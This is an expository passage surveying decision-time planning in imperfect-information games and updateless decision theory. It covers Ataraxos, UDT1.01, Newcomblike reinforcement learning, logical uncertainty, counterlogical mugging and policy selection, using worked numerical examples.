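*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) avoids public belief states. It treats planning during play as one more step of the learning that produced the strategy. In many learning methods, including CFR, the change at each information set depends only on the values of the acts there under the current strategies. A player can therefore make the change only at the information sets it reaches and still play exactly as if it had updated its whole strategy before the game.

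A simplified version of the step is

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × e^(value of a / η)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and a larger η keeps the new strategy closer to the old one. Suppose that player 2 in the coin game guesses heads a quarter of the time but expects player 1 to follow the blueprint, so that heads has a probability of 60%. Guessing heads is then worth 0.2 to player 2 and guessing tails is worth −0.2. With η = 1, the step raises the frequency of guessing heads from 25% to 33%. Player 1 could take advantage of this, but only to average 0.08. Unsafe re-solving would have gone straight to 100% and let player 1 average 0.75. With η = 0.1, the step goes to 95%, so the method protects the player only if the steps are small.

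*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that uses this approach. One neural network chooses moves and estimates who is winning, and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces, plays out each candidate move against them, and averages the results. It then updates its probabilities for the current move once. In the match reported below, it ran 1,000 simulations to a depth of 40 moves, which took about 1.3 seconds.

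The opponent was Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Over 20 games, Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars. An earlier program that used about 500 times as much computing had not matched the best humans. Sokota and colleagues also used the method to set new records in Hanabi with two, three, four and five players.

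### Longer planning during play

Several steps might help more than one. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) let a program keep training its network on the current subgame for as long as time allowed. They used both a version of the gadget game and unsafe re-solving with a penalty for moving away from the blueprint.

They proved that the penalty limits the damage even if training runs until the strategy stops changing. If a player re-solves a whole game in this way, starting from strategies with exploitability ε, the result has exploitability of at most

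ε + R × √(4ε / η)

where R is the largest payoff and η is now the strength of the penalty. The bound is loose. With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and η = 1, it allows exploitability to rise from 0.01 to 0.21. It also requires the penalty to keep pulling towards the original blueprint. In a small test game, when the reference point moved along with the strategy, the program drifted towards a best response to its expected opponent, which another opponent could exploit. And if the program re-solves only a subgame, the bound applies within that subgame and not to the strategy as a whole.

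In three small games, all the methods improved weak blueprints, and the gadget game helped most. With the strongest blueprints in two of the games, the gadget game made the strategy slightly more exploitable. Kubicek and colleagues think this happened because training hadn't fully converged and the sampled values were noisy, so the conditions for the safety guarantee did not hold.

Nobody can calculate exploitability in large games, so Kubicek and colleagues had to rely on matches there. A program that planned during play won more than 80% of its Battleship games against an opponent that didn't, and every version of this planning beat the single-step method that Ataraxos uses. Unsafe re-solving often did better than the gadget game. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that the gadget game slows learning because the program learns less from situations that the opponent would probably choose to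 leave. They also caution that matches measure exploitability imperfectly, since a strategy can beat the opponents it meets and still have weaknesses that none of them found.

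## A predictor that reads the whole policy

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor looks at a single entry in the agent's table, the reply to a demand for $100. A more powerful predictor could read every entry and let the next event depend on all of them together. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, asks how hard it is to plan in such a world, and what restrictions would make it manageable. (Diffractor is a pseudonym, and *UDT1.01* is a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum.)

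### The general case

The agent makes n decisions, and one observation follows each. The world is a function e that takes the history so far and the agent's entire policy π, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. In a POMDP, what the agent would do in other histories makes no difference to these probabilities. Here it can. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of each complete history x, which has a utility U(x) between 0 and 1. UDT1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole map, picks the policy with the highest value of

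Σₓ Pr(x | π, e) × U(x)

The obvious method is to score every policy and pick the best, but five decisions with two acts and two observations already allow about 2.1 billion policies. The running time is *double-exponential*, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Backward induction can't shorten the search, because changing a late act may now change the probability of an earlier observation or of an event in another branch by an amount that depends on the rest of the policy.

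Even describing the world takes too long, because the description needs a probability for every combination of history, policy and next observation. Diffractor estimates that this requires roughly |O|ⁿ⁺¹ × |A|^(|O|ⁿ) numbers, where n is the number of decisions, |O| the number of possible observations and |A| the number of acts. With five decisions, two possible observations and two acts, that is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ numbers. An updateless agent seems to manage without learning anything only because the problem statement has already supplied them all.

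No cleverer algorithm helps in general. For any policy, there is a world that gives a good outcome to agents with exactly that policy and a terrible outcome to everyone else. A policy with one wrong entry out of 31 does as badly as one with all 31 wrong, so a failed attempt rules out only the policy tried. An agent that can only try policies out would need about a billion attempts on average. An agent that can read the world's rules might find the right policy at once, but the rules could be a long list of logical clauses about the entries, and finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard in the number of entries.

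Diffractor thinks work on updateless decision theory stalled for about a decade because people were trying to handle all these worlds at once. Learning theory has a similar problem. If a property of n-bit strings can follow any rule, nobody can learn it without seeing nearly all 2ⁿ answers. Learning theorists make progress by assuming that the rule belongs to a smaller class.

### Influences that add up

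Diffractor's proposed restriction is *local affineness*. An affine function is a constant plus a weighted sum. With two acts and two observations, write π(h′) for the probability that the agent takes act 1 at history h′. A world is locally affine if, for every history h,

Pr(next observation is 1 | h, π) = c(h) + Σ m(h, h′) × π(h′)

where the sum runs over all the histories h′ at which the agent might act. The weight m(h, h′) is the influence of the act at h′ on what happens after h. It is the same whatever the agent does elsewhere.

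Counterfactual mugging fits this pattern if the being gives the gift with the same probability that the agent pays when asked. The chance of a gift after tails is then 0 + 1 × π(demand). The pattern no longer holds if the being demands money in two different situations and rewards only agents who would pay in both. The chance of a gift is then π₁ × π₂, so the effect of the first act on that chance depends on the second.

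A locally affine world needs one weight for each pair of histories, so its description takes only about |A| × |O|²ⁿ⁺¹ numbers.

| Decisions | Numbers to describe any world | Numbers to describe a locally affine world |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 5 | about 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 4,096 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10³¹¹ | about 4.2 million |

These figures are rough upper bounds. With five decisions there are 31 histories, each needing 31 weights and a constant, so 992 numbers are enough. The description still grows exponentially with the number of decisions, but no longer doubly exponentially.

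The agent can approximate any smooth world by an affine one near its current policy, just as a tangent approximates a curve, so the restriction is less severe than it looks. If the agent pays half the time in each of the two situations, the tangent to π₁ × π₂ is ½π₁ + ½π₂ − ¼. This formula is exact at the current policy and nearly exact close to it, but for an agent that always refuses, it gives an impossible probability of −¼. Diffractor therefore calls a world *strongly* locally affine only if the formula gives valid probabilities for every policy.

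### How long an early commitment lasts

An agent that follows a plan made before it knew anything may be stuck with a bad plan. Diffractor uses the weights to work out when this happens. The *influence measure* of a history b assigns to every other history b′ the absolute value of the weight m(b, b′). If that value is 0.03, switching from one act to the other at b′ changes the probabilities of what comes after b by three percentage points.

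Suppose the agent has reached b′ and wants to know whether to do what works best there or what would have made the first observation turn out well. As a rough test, it can compare the probability of reaching b′ with the influence of b′ on the first observation. If it had a 20% chance of getting here and its act shifts the first observation by 3 points, the ordinary consequences will usually dominate. If it had only a 0.1% chance of getting here, the influence on the start will usually dominate, and the agent should keep to the early plan. (A full calculation also adds up the influences on later observations and on other branches, weighted by how likely those are.)

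An early commitment stops governing the agent in the long run if, along every endless history,

(1/n) × Σ m_b(hᵢ) / μ(hᵢ) → 0 as n grows

where hᵢ is the first i observations of that history, μ is its probability, m_b is the influence on some early situation b, and the sum runs from i = 0 to n. The agent defers to its earlier self roughly when the ratio exceeds 1. If the average ratio goes to zero, the fraction of decisions governed by the early situation does too.

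The world that rewards a single policy fails this test badly. If an agent already has the right policy, deviating at any history loses the reward, so the influence is 1 at every history, while the probability of a history shrinks as it gets longer. An agent that takes such a world seriously might follow the rewarded policy forever. No observation could change this, because the agent could always think that it was inside a prediction and that deviating would spoil the real outcome.

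Strong local affineness rules this out. The next observation is most probable when the agent takes act 1 wherever the weight is positive and act 0 wherever it is negative, and least probable when the agent does the reverse. The difference between these two probabilities is the sum of all the influences, so that sum is at most 1. The agent defers at a history only if the history's influence is at least as large as its probability, so the probabilities of all such histories also add up to at most 1. Their sum is the expected number of times the agent will defer to any one early situation.

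Some unlucky agents may still defer for ever. Suppose a fair coin decides each observation, and the influence on the start is ½ after one tail, ¼ after two tails in a row, and so on, and zero after any other sequence. An agent that keeps seeing tails defers every time. The expected number of deferrals is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, but only because long runs of tails are rare.

### The Surprise Game

Diffractor's *Surprise Game* shows that UDT1, which chooses one act at a time, may do worse than UDT1.1 even in a locally affine world. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting yields 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, the probability that the agent's policy assigns to fighting.

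Each probability here is affine in the policy. The agent fights with probability p, and the monster is prepared with probability p. But the expected utility multiplies them:

(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The expected payoff is highest when the agent fights with probability p = ¼, where it equals 9/16. Never fighting gives 0.5 and always fighting gives 0. As p increases, the payoff changes at a rate of 0.5 − 2p, so the gain from fighting slightly more often depends on how often the agent already fights. In larger games, the gain from changing the policy at one history can depend on the policy at many others, and finding the best policy again means maximising a complicated polynomial, as it did for agents with imperfect recall.

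### Following the gradient

Diffractor therefore gives up on the global optimum and looks for a way to climb towards a good local one. The agent estimates its own policy, works out which act would raise expected utility most if taken slightly more often at its current history, and takes that act.

This can work even in the Surprise Game, where the agent ought to randomise. Suppose the agent plays repeatedly and uses the fraction of past rounds in which it fought as its estimate of p. It fights when the estimate is below ¼ and otherwise takes the safe reward. Starting from an estimate of 0, it fights in rounds 1, 6, 10, 14 and every fourth round after that, so its frequency settles at ¼, the right value, without any coin tosses. The method fails if the monster can predict individual rounds, because it will be prepared for every fight. Diffractor wants the estimates to come from a *logical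 inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved and improves them over time. A regular pattern in the agent's behaviour would change the inductor's estimates, and so change the behaviour. A monster that predicts no better than the inductor then couldn't anticipate each fight.

The estimated policy also gives the numbered copies a shared estimate of each other's choices, which they lacked under UDT1. If both think that copy 1 chooses A 60% of the time, copy 2 expects $6 from B and $4 from A, so it chooses B. Once the estimates reflect this, copy 1 has a reason to choose A. Sharing the estimate is enough for them to coordinate, so nobody has to pick the winning map for them. They can still get stuck at a poor local optimum.

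Diffractor hopes that bad local optima will be uncommon because a policy's many entries give the agent many directions in which to improve. Neural network training is an encouraging precedent, as are the tests on imperfect-recall problems, where local search usually did well. Diffractor reports no tests on worlds with predictors.

### UDT1.01

According to the sequence's contents page, the eighth of ten posts will give an algorithm, but in December 2025 the page listed only the first five posts. The earlier posts describe in words what the algorithm, also called UDT1.01, is meant to do.

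UDT1.01 comes from applying the gradient method to procedures for choosing acts. At each history, the agent considers which procedure it should use slightly more often. Unlike a table written in advance, a procedure can use calculations that the agent finishes only when it reaches that history. Diffractor reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, shifting a little probability to UDT1.01 at any history does at least as well as shifting it to any other procedure, whatever procedures the agent now uses. The proof covers only small changes to what the agent already does, so it doesn't rule out the agent ending up at a poor local optimum.

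The procedure that emerges is itself close to the gradient method for acts. It adds up four kinds of terms. Three of them are for the effects of an act, and they draw on the beliefs of different versions of the agent:

| Effect of the act | Example | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| On the future (*causal*) | Selling a painting | Its own present beliefs |
| On the past (*retrocausal*) | Paying a driver who rescued the agent only after predicting that it would pay | Those of the past self whose situation depends on the prediction |
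| On other branches (*acausal*) | Paying in counterfactual mugging | Those of the latest past self who didn't yet know which branch would happen |

UDT1.01 uses the best-informed past self that could still have made a useful commitment. A self from after the coin landed would no longer count the other branch, and one from much earlier would rather leave the commitment to a better-informed successor. If the stakes in the present branch turn out to be far higher than the past self expected, the causal term can outweigh the others, so the commitment isn't absolute.

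The fourth term, which Diffractor hadn't expected, corrects for cases where an earlier self thought the later self would make a predictable mistake, because committing early has an effect that making the same decision later doesn't. For example, if an opponent will back down on seeing a signed contract but is too unsophisticated to predict what the agent will decide next week, the agent should sign now.

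Otherwise, waiting is usually better, for the same reason that the painting owner did better by seeing the offer first. The argument for waiting assumes that committing to an act now is worth no more than the agent expects its later self to think the act is worth. This assumption fails for the contract and for any agent whose later estimates are predictably wrong. Diffractor calls it the most dubious step in the argument, and considers the assumptions behind UDT1.01 as a whole worryingly strong.

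Diffractor also couldn't get UDT1.01 to work with a logical inductor. One obstacle is that the agent needs estimates about exponentially many histories. Diffractor found a way for an inductor to represent these estimates implicitly and produce them when needed, but this wasn't enough to combine the two.

### Remembering the branches that did not happen

One part of the problem has a neater solution. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor developed, concerns agents that have a set of possible models of the world and judge each policy by the model in which it does worst. When such an agent reaches a history, it keeps two extra numbers for each model. One is λ, the probability of getting there, and the other is b, the expected utility contributed by the branches that didn't happen. It then scores each act by

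λ × (expected utility from here on) + b

Suppose a fair coin lands heads and the agent must choose X or Y. In the first model, X yields 10 and Y yields 4, and tails would have yielded nothing. In the second, X yields nothing and Y yields 4, and tails would have yielded 20. An agent that forgets about tails compares a worst case of 0 for X with 4 for Y, and chooses Y. An agent that keeps the extra numbers scores X at ½ × 10 + 0 = 5 in the first model and 0 + 10 = 10 in the second, so its worst case is 5. Y scores 2 and 12, so its worst case is 2. This agent chooses X, as it would have before the toss.

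Computing b exactly still requires working out what the agent would have done in the other branches, but the agent needs only one number to summarise them. Diffractor uses the same idea to simplify UDT1.01. An earlier self needs to know only how each later act changes overall expected utility, not how it affects every other situation. For five decisions, this reduces the rough count from 4,096 numbers to 64. The count still grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Grouping similar histories, as poker programs group similar hands, could make the growth polynomial, but Diffractor knows of no principled way to do the grouping.

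### What ordinary learners do

Most artificial agents learn a policy from rewards rather than calculating it from a description of the world. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what happens when the rewards and the next state depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. They call such a world a *Newcomblike decision process*. In their example, a self-driving car with a cautious driving style may do well in trials where other drivers don't know what to expect, but do worse once they learn that it always gives way and start cutting in.

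The name comes from *Newcomb's problem*. An agent can take one opaque box, or that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. In Bell and colleagues' version, with smaller rewards, an agent that takes one box with probability p has the following expected rewards:

- one box: 10p
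- both boxes: 5 + 10p
- the whole policy: 5 + 5p

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. But the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

*Value-based* learners keep a running estimate of the reward each act brings and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy settles down, it must settle on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one that takes only acts that are best given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner can't settle on the best policy. (A learner that stops exploring early may stick with one box, simply because it has too little experience of taking both.)

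The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, act 1 always brings 1 more than act 2, but both lose 100 × (p − ½)², where p is the probability of act 1. The best policy takes act 1 with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes act 1 and earns −24. In the Surprise Game, fighting brings 1 − p, where p is now the probability of fighting, and the safe option brings 0.5. A learner can therefore settle only at p = ½, where it earns 0.5, the same as if it never fought.

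The absent-minded driver's best policy always passed a similar test. As in counterfactual mugging, an agent that thinks it might be the predictor's copy has a reason to take one box. But a learner gets rewards only as the original agent, so its average rewards don't reflect that reason.

Sometimes the ratifiable policy is the best one. In *Death in Damascus*, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death can predict the man's policy but not his coin tosses, and waits in the city the man is more likely to choose. In the version Bell and colleagues study, Death picks each city with the same probability as the man. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. Ratifiable policies also do well against a zero-sum opponent who sees the learner's policy and responds optimally, as in rock-paper-scissors.

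### Learners that never settle

If rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. An *ε-greedy* learner usually takes the act with the highest estimated value and occasionally picks one at random. In Death in Damascus, it can never adopt the ratifiable policy of choosing each city with probability one half. It favours one city until that city's estimated value falls below the other's, then switches.

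A *softmax* learner is more flexible because it can mix acts whose estimates are close. It chooses each act with probability proportional to e^(estimate / temperature). Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant where being caught in Aleppo still yields 5 and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran most cooling schedules 20,000 times, and the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

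They also constructed a problem with three acts where softmax learners almost surely never settle. The only ratifiable policy chooses each act a third of the time, but the rewards push learners away when they get close to it.

A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks best. Once the learner switches to paper, scissors looks best, and so on. In experiments, ε-greedy learners kept cycling through the three acts, and each cycle took longer than the last because they had more past experience to outweigh. Bell and colleagues believe that neither the policies nor the overall frequencies of the acts ever converge, but they haven't proved it.

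A learner can avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies instead of acts. It will then come to favour the best policy among those it considers. But there are usually far too many policies to try each one, so it has to generalise from a few. Bell and colleagues mention neural networks that estimate a policy's value from a description of it, but say it remains to be seen whether they are practical.

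### Stable policies and optimal ones

Since 2023, other researchers have studied much the same situation under the name *performative reinforcement learning*. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the world it brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative policy would get more reward in the world the alternative would bring about. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable and taking one is optimal.

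The standard method is to deploy a policy, observe how the world changes, find the best policy for the changed world, and repeat. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this method aims only for a stable policy, which may be suboptimal. The paper aims for the optimal policy instead. Methods that aim for the optimal policy need extra assumptions about how the world responds.

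Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies what a learner can achieve without such assumptions, even if a slight change in policy changes the world abruptly. The learner may draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode, and the world responds to the policy drawn. Mandal's algorithm runs a separate learning rule in each state, much as CFR does at each information set in poker. Its mixture approaches *local* stability, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds.

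Local and global stability both weight the gain from changing an act in each state by how often that state is visited. Local stability uses visits under the current policies, while global stability uses visits under the alternative policy, and so detects improvements that depend on reaching states the learner now rarely sees. Mandal constructs a world in which a mixture can be perfectly stable locally, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If the policy can have only a limited effect on how states follow one another, the learner can get close to global stability, but an error proportional to that limit may remain, which a learner that sees only its own experience can't remove.

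Even perfect global stability wouldn't help in Newcomb's problem. The comparison holds the predictor's response fixed, so any mixture that sometimes takes one box looks worse than always taking both.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) instead built a learner that uses the infra-Bayesian update. It stores only the corners of each set of models, because the worst case is always at a corner and the update never creates new ones. The learner earned the best possible reward in Newcomb's problem, where classical agents did worse, and it had a lower worst-case loss than classical learners in a test with unknown probabilities. Aryal and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes, so it never has to deal with the tree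 of histories that makes choosing a whole policy take so much computation.

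## A bet on an uncomputed digit of pi

An agent learns about coins, cards and opponents by observing them, but it can also be uncertain about things it hasn't had time to work out by thinking. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with an example, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes the digit, but an agent that can't compute it may as well treat it as equally likely to be odd or even.

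Suppose the being in counterfactual mugging uses such a digit instead of a coin. It asks the agent for $100 if the digit is even, and pays the agent $1,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have handed over the $100 when asked. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this *counterlogical mugging*. Before the agent computes the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450, as with the coin. But by the time the agent is asked for the $100, it may have computed the digit and know that an odd digit was never possible.

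*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argues for paying anyway. An agent that can't compute the digit has to write a program that will face the demand and will be able to compute the digit. The agent only has to decide whether the program pays. With the payoffs above, this means taking or declining a bet that wins $1,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent willing to bet on unknown digits at all should take the bet, so it writes a program that pays even if the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. If the program is the same agent at a later time, refusing to pay goes against what the agent's earlier self would have chosen.

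The program shouldn't ignore the digit altogether. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* points out that if someone offers an ordinary bet on its parity, the program should compute the digit and bet accordingly. The method in the notes chooses which program to run next, instead of which act to take. It gets its probabilities from randomly generated proofs, some of which start from a false assumption about the digit.

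The agent's prior must also be uncertain about the digit. With these payoffs, paying is the better policy only if the prior gives an odd digit a probability above 1/11. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a prior that favours simple patterns. A sequence that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer description than pi itself, which a short program can print. Such a prior therefore favours the true digit, even if the agent has never computed it.

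### What the being has to imagine

With a coin, the being can predict the agent by running a copy and telling it that the coin landed heads. But a copy that is told an odd digit of pi is even can calculate the digit and find that the being is wrong. In an early discussion, one reader saw that an agent could exploit this by paying only if its own calculation gives an odd digit. If the digit is even, the agent refuses and loses nothing. If it is odd, the copy calculates this and pays, so the agent gets $1,000. This policy is worth $500, compared with $450 for always paying.

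In Nesov's version of the problem, the being closes the loophole by altering the copy's program so that the step that computes the parity always returns "even". The copy then refuses, and the agent gets nothing. This works well if the agent's knowledge of the digit comes from a single step. It is much less clear what the being should alter if the fact is something like "1 is odd", which the agent uses everywhere. Another reader concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if an odd digit were even, and that the result depends on how the being's own program works. The arguments that follow assume the being has some workable method.

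### Observations that nobody planned for

A policy could be a table with entries for the results of calculations as well as for outside events. One entry might be "if the being asks for $100 and the digit is even, pay". Diffractor explains why no such table can be complete.

In Diffractor's terms, an observation is any data that affects what the agent does. It is *plannable* if the agent could write a table entry for it in advance, and *unplanned* if the agent can't or didn't. Many unplanned observations arise while the agent is working out the table. For example, the agent has to estimate how likely various events are and how much its decisions in wartime affect the chance of war. These estimates affect what it does, because it would have chosen a different table if they had been different, but the table has no entries for them.

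Adding the missing entries creates a need for more entries. Suppose an agent makes five decisions and gets one of two observations between each decision and the next. If a calculation with two possible results also finishes each time, the tree branches four ways instead of two, and the number of policies rises from about 2.1 billion to more than 10¹⁰². To choose among these policies, the agent needs new estimates, such as how much an act it takes after estimating its influence at 0.03 would affect its prospects if it had instead estimated −0.02. The larger table has no entries for these estimates either, and adding them enlarges the table again and requires still more estimates.

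This is the best argument that an agent with limited computing power must update on something. The agent can't plan its reaction to every result that influences it, because it needs some results to tell a good plan from a bad one. Replacing the table with a short program doesn't help. The rule "Pay, whatever the digit turns out to be" covers every result in one line, but the agent still has to estimate the value of following it.

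*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) treats the difficulty as one of delegation. An agent that already knows all of mathematics and will only make outside observations is as capable at the start as it will ever be, and its later selves can follow its table without thinking. An agent still learning mathematics has to hand control to later selves that are more capable than it is and that it doesn't fully understand.

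The agent can still plan for observations that it can list, such as how a coin lands, and for a particular digit of pi if it thinks of that digit in time. So the argument doesn't show that the agent must update on everything. Reacting to an unplanned result also doesn't require the agent to ignore the other branches, since UDT1.01 uses such results to take those branches into account.

Research on whether agents can trust their later selves has met the same problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the world responds only to what the agent does, not to how it decides. They found this unsatisfying because UDT1.1 settles every decision in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. They don't think a powerful agent could feasibly work this way. UDT1 is more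 realistic in this respect, but their first proof for it has to assume that the agent faces no coordination problems like the one with the numbered copies.

### Letting an early guess choose the policy

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a compromise that uses a logical inductor, the kind of algorithm Diffractor wanted for UDT1.01's estimates. The inductor runs a market in which simple programs trade on whether mathematical statements are true, and it uses the prices as probabilities. Traders profit from any persistent pattern of error in the prices until their trades correct it.

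Let n be the number of steps the agent can spend on a decision, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n. For a billion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 30. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. It looks at a set of policies, each of which is a program that takes the inductor's state after n steps and returns an act. It uses the early probabilities to estimate the expected utility of each policy, and picks the best.
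3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps.
4. It gives the resulting state to the policy it picked, and does what the policy prescribes.

The agent occasionally picks a policy at random to correct false beliefs about policies it would otherwise never try. The set of policies grows with n, but it has to grow slowly, because if the agent picks the highest of many rough estimates, that estimate will usually be too high.

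In counterlogical mugging, the early state assigns probability 1/2 to the digit being odd, so it picks a policy of paying. The agent then pays even though it has since learned that the digit is even. For an ordinary bet on the parity, the early state picks the policy of looking up the digit in the later state and betting accordingly. The same rule for choosing policies therefore leads the agent to use its later knowledge in the ordinary bet but not in the mugging.

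The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor did and is then tempted to take both boxes. If f(n) is small enough, the predictor can reproduce the calculation that picks the policy. The early state then gains by picking the policy of taking one box, because the predictor will foresee this and fill that box.

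In another of Demski's examples, a blackmailer who can predict the agent sends a letter demanding money if either a rare disaster has struck or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Paying doesn't make the disaster less likely, so the early state picks a policy of ignoring the letter.

The early stage must end before the inductor computes the digit, or the agent will refuse to pay. But if it ends too soon, the probabilities are so poor that the agent may commit itself to a foolish policy. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* notes that logical inductors have essentially no guarantee about the quality of their early beliefs. An agent that wants to pay even when the digit is easy to compute must choose its policy sooner, and so must take stranger possibilities seriously. Demski offers no principled way to set the length of the early stage and calls the method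 a "dirty hack".

In a comment, Richard Ngo suggested adding an even shorter stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on this problem, replied that an extra stage gives more protection against knowing too much, but also makes the agent decide when it knows even less. In Soto's view, nobody can find the right length for every case without already knowing which information the agent should use.

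One of Demski's problems seems to defeat the method however long the early stage is. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of a random choice of policy, but not if it crosses for any other reason. The agent gets 5 for staying put, 10 for crossing safely, and 0 if the bridge blows up. Demski sketches a proof that the agent eventually concludes that crossing always leads to an explosion, and from then on crosses only when it is choosing at random. A shorter early stage only delays this, because any early stage that grows with n will eventually be long enough for the agent to find the proof. Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful checking.

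### Learning and commitment

In 2024, Soto argued that the choice of f(n) reflects a more general trade-off. An agent that computes a digit of pi and lets its actions depend on the answer does better wherever the digit is useful. But it gives up the coordination between what it does if the digit is even and what it does if the digit is odd, and that coordination earns the $450.

An agent that knew which situations it would face could have both benefits. If the digit will matter only in a television quiz, the agent can decide to compute it for the quiz and to act everywhere else as if it didn't know it. Usually, though, the agent doesn't know which situations it will face, so it has to decide which information to use before it understands what the information is good for. Waiting until it has learned everything doesn't help, because if its choice of what to use then depends on what it has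 learned, it has already lost the commitment, and if the choice doesn't depend on that, the agent is being updateless.

The trade-off is sharpest when agents try to predict one another. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, gives the other a reason to commit to going straight. Even thinking about what the other driver will do can have this effect, if the other can predict the conclusion. Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought much, but they will crash if they both commit to going straight.

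Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory was a forerunner of Dai's theory, objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Information can hurt such an agent only if someone punishes it for learning something.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. The difficulty is deciding in advance which acts should depend on what it learns. Making more acts depend on it lets the agent respond well to what others do, but sometimes lets them exploit the agent. The best balance depends on the agent's prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

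Yudkowsky's point seems right for an agent that can compute the best policy for a good prior, since that policy already specifies how to use every piece of information. An agent with limited computing power has to choose its policy while its beliefs are still poor, and Soto's objection applies to that choice.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

In the discussion below Soto's post, one reader suggested that an agent should update on everything it computes but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay when the being tosses a coin and refuse when the being uses a digit that the agent has computed. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it wouldn't rush into commitments in Chicken. It would lose money in counterlogical mugging, but the reader doubted that such situations are common.

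Soto replied that the same structure may be common in bargaining, where each side tries to work out what the other will do. An agent that always updates on its calculations may be at a disadvantage against agents that don't. The earlier argument about writing a program also applies, because an agent that can't yet compute the digit would gain $450 on average by changing itself into one that pays. The reader accepted some losses of this kind and pointed out that the agent could sometimes make a binding commitment instead.

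Soto also questioned whether anyone can draw a sharp line between calculations and observations. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* describes a safe that holds an unknown fact about the world and opens once someone solves a mathematical problem. Not knowing the contents is much the same as not knowing the solution. An agent might also read the digit off a calculator's screen, which would be an observation of a calculation. The reader answered that the line is clear enough for any one agent, because it can count whatever it works out internally as a calculation. The reader added that different agents needn't draw the line in the same place.

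In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about empirical facts and doubts that this makes sense for mathematical ones, but he suspects there is no clean boundary between the two.

### Revising the prior

Another compromise is to let the agent change its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents that have failed to think of some possibility at all. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its original plan, while an *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about. It then switches to the best policy for that prior among those consistent with its past actions.

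Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her perfectly. Alice plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting the opponent to foresee this and swerve. If the opponent goes straight instead, it occurs to her that some opponents might be crazy and always go straight. She loses 1 if she swerves now and 10 if she crashes, so she should swerve if her prior probability of a crazy opponent should have been above 1/10. If she decides it should have been ½, keeping to her plan would lose her 5 on average.

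A sane opponent can take advantage of this by going straight just to put the idea into her head. Alice could protect herself by refusing to revise her plan whenever someone might exploit the revision, but she would then crash into every crazy opponent. Macé and colleagues prefer that she revise, even though opponents can sometimes exploit this, because revising is optimal under the prior she now thinks she should have had. They set aside uncertainty about mathematics. An agent that computes a digit of pi already knew that the digit might be even, so it hasn't discovered a new possibility, and their rule alone doesn't determine whether it should pay.

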